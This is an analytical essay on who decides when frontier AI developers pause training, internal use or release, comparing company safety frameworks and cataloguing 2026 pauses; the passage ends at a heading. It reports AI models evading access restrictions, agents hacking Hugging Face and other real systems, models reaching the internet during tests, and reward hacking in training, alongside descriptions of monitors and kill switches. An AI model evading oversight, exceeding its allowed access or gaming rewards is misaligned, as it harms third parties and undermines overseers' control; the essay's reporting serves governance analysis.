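# Why frontier AI developers decide for themselves when to pause

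## What is a pause decision, and what part could an outside body play in it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are five such companies. Each has published a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, the safeguards it will add if it finds them, and the people who then decide what to do. Those people work for the company or sit on its board. Outsiders may advise them, sometimes in public, but the companies have kept the binding decision for themselves.

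Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, and METR now compares the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By the time of that comparison, twenty companies had promised a framework, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR found that twelve had one. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires the largest developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, though each company still defines its own thresholds.

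### From a test result to a decision

During a model's training and again before its release, the company's testers try to find the most dangerous things it can do. They have to try hard, because a test done with little effort makes a model look weaker than it is. They then compare the result with a capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability at which the company has said in advance that it needs stronger safeguards. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

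OpenAI, for instance, has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to sell the model. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

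When a model's safeguards are not ready, someone has to decide whether to wait or go ahead anyway. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies, including Anthropic, had both. In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and kept some narrower ones.

Someone has to judge whether the test was hard enough, whether a result close to the line counts as crossing it, and whether the safeguards will hold. Whoever judges may also have a stake in the answer. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old one gave the company a motive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause.

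A pause is a deliberate halt or delay, for safety reasons, in a model's training, internal use or release. The pause decision is the binding choice to start, continue or end a pause, as distinct from advice about it. A company that stops when an outside body tells it to, but restarts when it likes, has given up only half of the decision, because it still controls when the pause ends.

"Pause" can also mean a halt to AI development across the whole field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. These positions are consistent because the delay, which is a pause in the sense defined above, affects only one company's model.

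### Training, internal use and release

Pretraining is the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data, and it is the longest and most expensive part of development, as UA.News explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A company can delay a training run or stop one partway through. Once the model exists, the company's own staff usually use it first, to write code and do research, including research on the model's successor, before the company releases it to customers.

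Release is the easiest of these to hold back. It happens on a particular date, and everyone can see it. The company can also hold back only part of it. Anthropic's Mythos model was good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic at first limited it to selected partners, and later released a different version without those abilities. A company that delays a release loses sales and perhaps some of its lead, but it still has the model, and its researchers can go on learning from it.

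A training pause is much harder to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run it delayed by six weeks or will see the day the run begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. A training pause is also rarely complete. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, and Amodei says this research will make up for some of the lost time. Pauses in internal use have a similar weakness. Anthropic now waits fourteen days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at more capable ones, but it exempts safety work and decides for itself which research qualifies.

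A model's release is the easiest step for a company to withhold and for outsiders to watch, but withholding it is often too late, because harm can happen earlier. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a model with wide access inside a company could, in principle, sabotage the training of its successor. In July 2026, during a test by OpenAI, a swarm of the company's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives this attack as one of two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. An outside body whose power covered only releases would have had no authority over that test.

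### What an outsider can do

The two most important evaluators apart from METR are the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, and its American counterpart, a small unit of the Commerce Department. The American unit was long known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*).

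The part an outside body plays in a pause decision can vary greatly. Suppose a developer called Alder has just finished training a model. Alder's testers find that the model can coach someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of biology through making a dangerous pathogen, which crosses a threshold in Alder's framework. The filters that should block such requests are not ready, and one tester got around them in an afternoon. Alder had planned to release the model in three weeks.

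At the weak end of the scale, Alder asks for advice but makes the decision itself. Its safety staff call an expert on biological weapons, describe the result and ask how worried they should be. The expert knows only what Alder chooses to share, and may never learn what Alder did with the advice.

Testing gives the outside body evidence of its own. If Alder lets the UK institute try the model, the institute's staff may break the filters in an hour, or they may find that the model's instructions would fail in a real laboratory. Either result would make it harder for Alder's management to claim ignorance, but neither would bind the company. The American government is in much the same position. An executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary access to new models but does not oblige developers to seek approval, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should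 Be Able To Block New Models*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, takes third-party testing before release for granted by now but doubts that the tests have any real force.

An auditor checks whether Alder did what it had promised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for this sort of audit about once a year and limits it to procedure. Alder could pass such an audit and still release the model, as long as its staff ran the tests, recorded the result and collected the right signatures. An embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, can see more. Some bank supervisors work inside banks in much the same way. Amodei proposed the arrangement in September 2026, giving METR as an example of who might do it, and Anthropic has since begun working with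 such evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are giving them less than the full access they promised. An embedded evaluator could hear about Alder's filters within days and report the problem, but Alder would still decide whether to release.

In an external review, Alder hands over its safety case, the written argument that the model is safe enough, and the reviewer judges whether the argument is sound. If the reviewer publishes the verdict, Alder's customers and staff will read it, and management may well give way. Anthropic has made more detailed provision for this role than for any other. It asks reviewers for a public commentary within thirty days and lets them criticise anything, as long as they don't disclose its confidential information. But it commits to obtaining a review only for very capable models whose risk reports it has heavily redacted, and the commentary can arrive after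 the chief executive has decided.

The reviewer might go further and recommend that Alder delay the release until the filters have withstood two weeks of determined attack. Alder would then have a specific request to answer, and if the recommendation is public, a refusal will be public too. Alder could still go ahead with the release. But the recommendation can look like a veto to outsiders, especially if Alder has always done as the reviewer asked, because the difference is visible only when Alder refuses.

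If the outside body has a veto and uses it, Alder cannot release the model until that body agrees. Amodei asked for something like this in June 2026, when he argued that the government should be able to block the release of models that present unacceptable risks. By November he wanted regulators to have the same power over training and internal use, as Diario TI reported in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026). Alder could also sign a contract giving an independent institute the final say over its releases. But its rival Birch, which has an equally dangerous model and no such contract, could still release it as planned.

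At the strong end of the scale, the outside body can make every developer in the arrangement pause. If it finds that Alder's model has crossed the line, Birch and the others have to pause too, even if their own models have passed every test. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a system in which governments and developers would decide collectively when to slow down. That system comes close to the strong end, but the developers would keep a vote, and Birch might vote to keep going.

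### The outside veto and the shared trigger

Only these last two arrangements take the final decision away from the company. An outside veto lets a body independent of a company stop that one company's training, internal use or release. Under a shared trigger, one body's finding obliges every participating developer to pause. People often discuss both as "outside control" and then mistake an argument against one for an argument against the other.

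Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a serious reason for Alder to refuse a veto that applies only to Alder, because Birch would carry on. The argument is much weaker against a shared trigger that stops Birch too, since the remaining worry is about developers outside the arrangement, for example in China. Anthropic also writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, so it does not treat its argument as a case against outside control in general.

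Competition law is more of an obstacle to an agreement between developers than to a contract with an outside body. If Alder and Birch set up a shared trigger, they are competitors agreeing to hold back their products, whereas a contract between Alder and an independent institute involves no competitor. Amodei's plan of September 2026 reflects this difference. Anthropic could commit itself to embedded evaluators without asking anyone, but he describes some forms of coordination between companies as "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

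Doubts about the outsiders' competence apply to both arrangements, but they are more serious for a shared trigger than for a veto, because if the institute misreads a test, the mistake pauses the whole industry instead of one company.

A conditional commitment is a promise that holds only if other developers verifiably meet the same standard. For example, Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet show the same. This resembles a shared trigger, but Anthropic weighs the evidence itself, so no outside body has any power under it.

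A legislature could also give a regulator a veto over every frontier developer. Amodei now proposes roughly this, with a qualified agency such as CAISSI setting the capability thresholds that companies currently write for themselves. Birch would then face the same test as Alder, without any agreement between them. The regulator would still decide on each company separately, so if Birch's filters worked, Birch could release its model while Alder waited. Under a shared trigger, Birch would have to wait too. The worries about domestic rivals and competition law would both be much weaker. But no company can create such a regulator by itself, so this option does not explain why a company has not, in the meantime, signed an agreement giving an outside body a veto over its own models.

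## Who has the final say under each developer's safety framework?

No frontier developer's framework gives an outside body the power to order a pause. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one senior colleague decide. At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides, and at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, executives or internal committees do. xAI's framework appears to have no clause on the matter. The closest thing to an exception is an Anthropic rule that requires the executives, in one situation, to get the consent of the board and a separate group of trustees. But Anthropic created that group, and it is part of the company's governance.

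The frameworks differ more in the checks on the decision than in who makes it. These checks include whether an outsider reads the evidence and whether the board must approve the decision or only hears about it afterwards. Who can change the rules also matters, because a company that finds a rule too burdensome can amend it.

### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Most of the procedure concerns the Risk Report, which the company has promised to publish every three to six months. In it, Anthropic describes its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date, which can be up to thirty days before publication. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, if they pose much greater risks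 of sabotage or runaway research than earlier models did.

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write the draft. They then ask colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, to look for weak points in it. Version 3.0, from February 2026, required separate internal reviewers to provide feedback, whereas version 3.4 only requires the company to ask for it.

The draft and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy. They make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. The officer also interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear and helps to propose changes to it.

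After the two approve the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal feedback. The trust is a small group that advises the company on AI risks and can appoint a majority of its board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Directors and trustees therefore usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it.

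The procedure changes when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on what its rivals are doing. Suppose the company concluded that a new model could help someone carry out a biological attack, but wanted to release it because a competitor already sold an equally dangerous one. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis, because the argument is that its own model adds little to an existing danger. If such an argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, and either could refuse. Anthropic must also discuss how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

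This is the policy's strongest check on the executives, and it applies where a company under commercial pressure would be most tempted to make excuses. Its weakness is that the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument about rivals played a major role. Presumably the decision falls to the officer, who interprets the policy, or to the executives who approve the report. If they thought the model was safe enough on its own merits, they would not need anyone's consent.

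Not every model has to wait for a Risk Report, either. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than the ones it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. For a model in internal use, it has thirty days to publish after determining that the model's risks go well beyond those it has already discussed. Staff could therefore be using a model for a month before anyone outside sees the reasoning. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic reviews whether such decisions still seem reasonable, which may improve later decisions but can't undo the ones already made.

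#### When outsiders review a Risk Report

Anthropic must get an external review only if a report meets two conditions. One is that the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In July it clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was constant or slowing for other reasons.

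The other condition for outside review is that Anthropic has cut so much from the public version of the report that readers couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. It seems that the chief executive, the officer, the board and the trust can each decide that it has. Requiring both conditions leaves large gaps. A report on an extremely capable model needs no outside review if Anthropic publishes nearly all of it, and a heavily cut report needs none if the model falls just short of the threshold.

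Version 3.2, from April 2026, partly filled these gaps. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review, public or private, of all or part of any Risk Report, even when the two conditions don't hold. The trust must also approve the reviewers, whereas version 3.0 only required Anthropic to consult the trust and the board about them. The trust can therefore insist on a review and reject a reviewer it considers too friendly to Anthropic, but it can't make Anthropic follow a reviewer's advice.

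Anthropic has fairly strict rules on who may serve as a reviewer. Reviewers need experience of testing models for dangerous abilities, including how such tests can mislead. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work and their superiors must not have close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic also wants reviewers with reasons to be candid, so it would avoid, for example, a team whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. That could rule out some of the most experienced evaluators, since only a few companies build frontier models and need such tests.

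A review can do little to stop a decision because of when it takes place. If the executives approve a report and send it to the board and the trust on 1 March, Anthropic has until 8 March to give it to the reviewer. It then asks the reviewer to comment publicly within thirty days, which could mean 7 April. By then the model may have been on sale for weeks. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review completed before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this, but even then the chief executive and the officer could approve the report before the review is finished.

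Anthropic removes material from the reviewers' copy of a report only where the law requires it or where sharing would damage the company's legal rights. Reviewers can also comment on the company's reasons for keeping parts secret. Since July, however, Anthropic has been free to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as every part has at least one reviewer. If a biology specialist read one chapter and a computer security specialist read another, neither would be in a good position to judge the overall risk.

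Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method behind a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Under the policy, neither finding has an automatic consequence. If METR had concluded that the risk was high, Anthropic would have had a serious public problem, but its chief executive would still have had the authority to go ahead. Williams and Freund think the reports make the company more transparent, but point out that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself.

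Anthropic says it treats external review as an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of work. It wants the reviewers' judgments to carry weight with the public and with its employees. It doesn't explain why the reviews should not be binding, and attributing this to the shortage of experienced reviewers would be a guess.

#### When Anthropic has to pause, and when it may

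In version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, Anthropic added that it may pause even when the policy does not require it to. Anthropic (2026) described this as a clarification, made after readers had found version 3.0 unclear, and said that it had always been free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. The change confirms that the executives can be more cautious than their own rules require, but it does not oblige them to be, and it gives nobody else a way to make them pause.

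The pauses that the policy requires depend on Anthropic's view of its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained any catastrophic risk. It can also end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether this situation applies and will then use its best judgment, so the company itself decides whether it is obliged to pause.

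Staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy to either the officer or at least one executive who does not report to the officer. A complaint about the officer goes to at least one board member. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Reports, which means many people inside the company could criticize a misleading public version. Employees can alert the board, but they have no vote on whether to pause.

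### OpenAI

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, decisions pass through an advisory group, the company's leadership and a committee of the board. The process begins with two reports, one on what a new model can do and one on how well its safeguards work. According to OpenAI's announcement of the update, the Safety Advisory Group reads both, estimates the risk that would remain with the safeguards in place, and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

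Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can approve or reject the recommendation, so a release could go ahead even if the group advised against it. OpenAI did not name the group's members when it published version 2 of the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell whether some of them were also responsible for the products under review.

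The last check at OpenAI is the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 and later that year made it an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, according to *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024). In a document for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee's task was to oversee major model releases. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions, so the directors have the final say if they choose to use it. But the framework doesn't require their approval before a release, so the leadership's decision stands if they do nothing.

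Anthropic's arrangement is stricter in one respect, because it requires the board's explicit approval whenever the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. OpenAI's has the advantage of a standing committee whose job is to watch these decisions. At both companies, how well directors can oversee these decisions depends on the information they get, most of which comes from the staff whose work they oversee.

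In July 2026 OpenAI broke up the team that prepared the evidence on catastrophic risks and divided its work among senior staff in other teams, with separate people responsible for biology and for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that no single team now has a full view of the risks. The advisory group could still combine the separate assessments, and specialists may well understand their own subjects better, but a danger that involves several subjects would be easier to miss.

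#### The new framework that OpenAI promised

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had found that Astra, then its next model, was close to the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks. The new version had apparently not appeared by late November, so the 2025 text is still the best guide to who decides.

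In May, before the announcement, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shows how the company's practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. At the time, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and feedback. The older rules concentrate on release and call for safeguards during development only at the highest threshold, so this would fill a gap. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for these practices. Such a rule would do the most good if someone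 other than the team in charge of the run could reject the documents.

The most recent document, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence is too weak, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Reviews now begin earlier in a model's life, but the same people still have the final say.

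OpenAI has, however, made one narrow kind of stop possible without its executives' approval. Its frontier models now train without an internet connection, and a monitoring system automatically halts the work and alerts security staff if it detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. The company has also built a central control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞 reports that this works whether or not the researchers' own programs include a way to stop. OpenAI still decides when work resumes after a halt.

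The advisory group also makes one kind of decision by itself. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publicly disclose a safety incident, and if staff disagree, the group decides. It therefore has more formal power over disclosing incidents than over releasing models.

Outsiders can see more of this process than they could a year ago. OpenAI has signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that can give these evaluators access to unfinished models, source code and researchers. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of work a training pause would stop. The evaluators will publish findings, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions no power to halt a run or delay a release.

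### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The other large developers' frameworks cover this point more briefly. The clauses below date from 2025, and some may have changed, because developers revise these documents often.

Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an early-warning level triggers a response plan, which one or more of Google's governance bodies must approve. These include a council on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and a wider council on trust and compliance. Before a general release, the appropriate body must also find the model's safety case adequate. An executive may find it harder to overrule a committee than an adviser, but all of these committees belong to Google. Google DeepMind aims to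 inform the relevant government authorities if a model poses a serious, unresolved danger to the public, but this gives the government no power over the release. The company published a third version of the framework in September 2025.

Meta's framework of February 2025 has a simpler procedure. Researchers, product teams and other reviewers assess the risk that remains after safeguards. A leadership team then asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the release. Outside experts help Meta work out which threats to look for but have no say in the decision.

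Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, is unusually clear about who decides. The executives in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, receive the test results with a recommendation and make the final decision. Microsoft places the process under its normal internal audit and board oversight.

Under Amazon's framework from the same month, testers report any dangerous result to the company's lawyers, the chief security officer and the senior vice-president in charge of the team that built the model. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguards and decides whether to go ahead. The senior vice-president is therefore one of the first people to learn of the result, and may also be the executive with the strongest interest in the model's success.

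xAI is the one company in this group whose framework, in the version of August 2025, appears to leave the question open. It provides for "risk owners", employees responsible for reducing particular risks, and for emergency measures that include shutting a system down for a time. But it has no clause on who decides whether a dangerous model may be released. Presumably the decision falls to Elon Musk, who runs the company, or to someone he chooses, but that is an inference from how companies normally work.

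| Developer and text | Who decides | Board's role | Outsiders' role | Does the outside role bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Usually hears afterwards; must approve, with the trust, if the case depends heavily on rivals | Review of some Risk Reports; annual check of procedure | No |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Leadership, on the advice of an internal group | Committee oversees; board can reverse a decision | Tests and expert opinions | No |
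| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Internal governance councils | No specific role | Governments may receive information | No |
| Meta, February 2025 | A leadership team | No specific role | Experts help to identify threats | No |
| xAI, August 2025 | No clause | No specific role | Some outside testing | No |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | General oversight | Expert advice and testing | No |
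| Amazon, February 2025 | Senior leadership | No specific role | Some outside testing | No |

None of the seven frameworks contains a shared trigger either.

### Who can change the rules

Each of these companies can change its framework without an outsider's consent. Anthropic has the clearest procedure, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has promised to publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn of a change until it is in force. The company has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

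Many of the changes are minor, and some, such as the trust's new powers, make the policy stricter. Others relax rules the company had found hard to keep. In 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued that the shorter deadline led to rushed work. It may have been right, but nobody outside the company had to agree.

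In a more consequential amendment in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard its policy required for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. The standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one made little difference to the risk.

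The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic's board approved a version of its safety framework without the general promise to pause, on the grounds that the company could not commit to stopping alone. Williams and Freund thought it better to be honest about such limits than to retain a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

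The board could also amend the trust's new powers, and even take away its right to request reviews, because the trustees have a right to be consulted on changes to the policy but not to block them. It would probably hesitate, since the trust can appoint most of the board's members.

OpenAI gives its leadership a larger part in amendments. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership then decides, as it does for releases. The people the framework is supposed to restrain can therefore change it, unless the board steps in. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it has promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

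Californian law puts some limits on this freedom. Under Senate Bill 53, a large developer that makes a significant change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within thirty days, but it doesn't need the state's approval. The developer must also comply with its published framework, though it can write one document for the law and keep a more ambitious one as a voluntary policy. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that its compliance framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on internal use. If he is right, the promises that California can enforce would do little to restrain Anthropic while only its staff are using a model.

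Because a developer can amend its own safety framework, it could give an outside body such as METR a veto and then remove it at the next revision. For the veto to survive a serious disagreement, it would need to be set out in law or in a contract the developer could not cancel by itself.

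## Who called the pauses of 2026?

The companies started and ended all but one of the known pauses of 2026. The exception came in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models and Anthropic shut both down for all its customers. In the other cases, there is no public sign that an evaluator, auditor or safety institute had the power to stop the work or let it resume.

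| When (2026) | What stopped | What prompted it | Who started and ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–30 June | Anthropic: customer access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US export-control order | US Commerce Department |
| Before 20 July | OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | The model evaded restrictions | OpenAI |
| July to 28 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for two weeks, its largest run for longer | Attack on Hugging Face; fears about Astra | OpenAI |
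| 23 July to August | Anthropic: cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | OpenAI's disclosure, then Anthropic's own incidents | Anthropic |
| From 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Astra's skill at cyberattacks | OpenAI |
| By mid-September | Meta: release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Meta |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and internal use of frontier models | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI |
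| Late September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal safety tests | OpenAI |
| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A decision to raise its own standards | Anthropic; training has yet to start |

### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's first pause ended several weeks before the public heard of it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model kept looking for ways around its access restrictions, which OpenAI's tests had not predicted. OpenAI withdrew access, retrained the model and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught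 considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. The post gives no dates for the pause and mentions no outsider in the decision to stop or to resume.

A day later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to the company's August technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The agents had also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name.

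In its research clusters, OpenAI first halted all work that let a frontier model run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each kind of work to decide whether it could safely resume. The company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It announced the pauses on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and said the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

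By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The next day it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acted before it was sure of the "Critical" rating, which it confirmed only on 1 September. Of all OpenAI's pauses in 2026, this one has the clearest basis in its written rules, because the Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards during development at that level. But OpenAI did not present the two-week halt as a requirement of the framework, and said it needed an approach that went beyond it.

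The US government learned of the Astra delay because OpenAI volunteered the information, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model, but did not say that their findings would determine when work could resume. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, explained the August measures by saying that OpenAI had always promised to act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety. As his wording suggests, the decision rests on the company's own judgment.

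OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, two days after METR published its investigation of the attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says only that the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. It mentions no outside approval and doesn't name who inside the company gave permission. Under the framework, the leadership would make this decision on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, but none of OpenAI's posts about its summer pauses confirms that this happened.

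OpenAI gave its own staff a clearer duty to stop work. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within thirty minutes that the alarm was false.

### Anthropic's summer halts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start reviewing the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents on 23 July. It found signs that Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all such tests the same day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All three involved test environments belonging to an outside company,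 Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines that should have been sealed off had internet access. Neither company had noticed, nor had the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach.

Anthropic soon restarted its internal tests but suspended outside tests of unreleased models for several weeks. It also suspended, for a similar "several weeks", its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) made this halt in training public. About two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic had stopped only part of its training, but readers of the earlier one could not have known that such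 a halt was under way or had just ended.

By the end of August most of the training was running again, with a new classifier (an automated detector) for escape attempts. Some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand. Anthropic did not cite a rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason for stopping or the test for resuming in either of its two posts.

The halt in outside testing also put the evaluators in a weak position. Before the halt ended, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that include sealing the test environment, checking the seal before each evaluation and monitoring the model in real time. The demands were reasonable, since the incidents had happened in an outside company's environment. Still, Anthropic could withhold the models until the evaluators agreed to its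 conditions, and an evaluator in that position would find it hard to tell the company when to stop.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute also reported an incident in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In its account, Anthropic mentions no request from the institute to halt anything. Anthropic planned to have METR review the incidents independently, but Reuters reported on 31 August that outside testing had already resumed.

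Anthropic also revealed two interruptions from earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model because the model had begun to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Training seems to have continued during that month, so the freeze was not quite a pause. Both cases suggest that Anthropic will accept some delay without outside pressure, although it waited months to tell the public.

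### September at OpenAI and Meta

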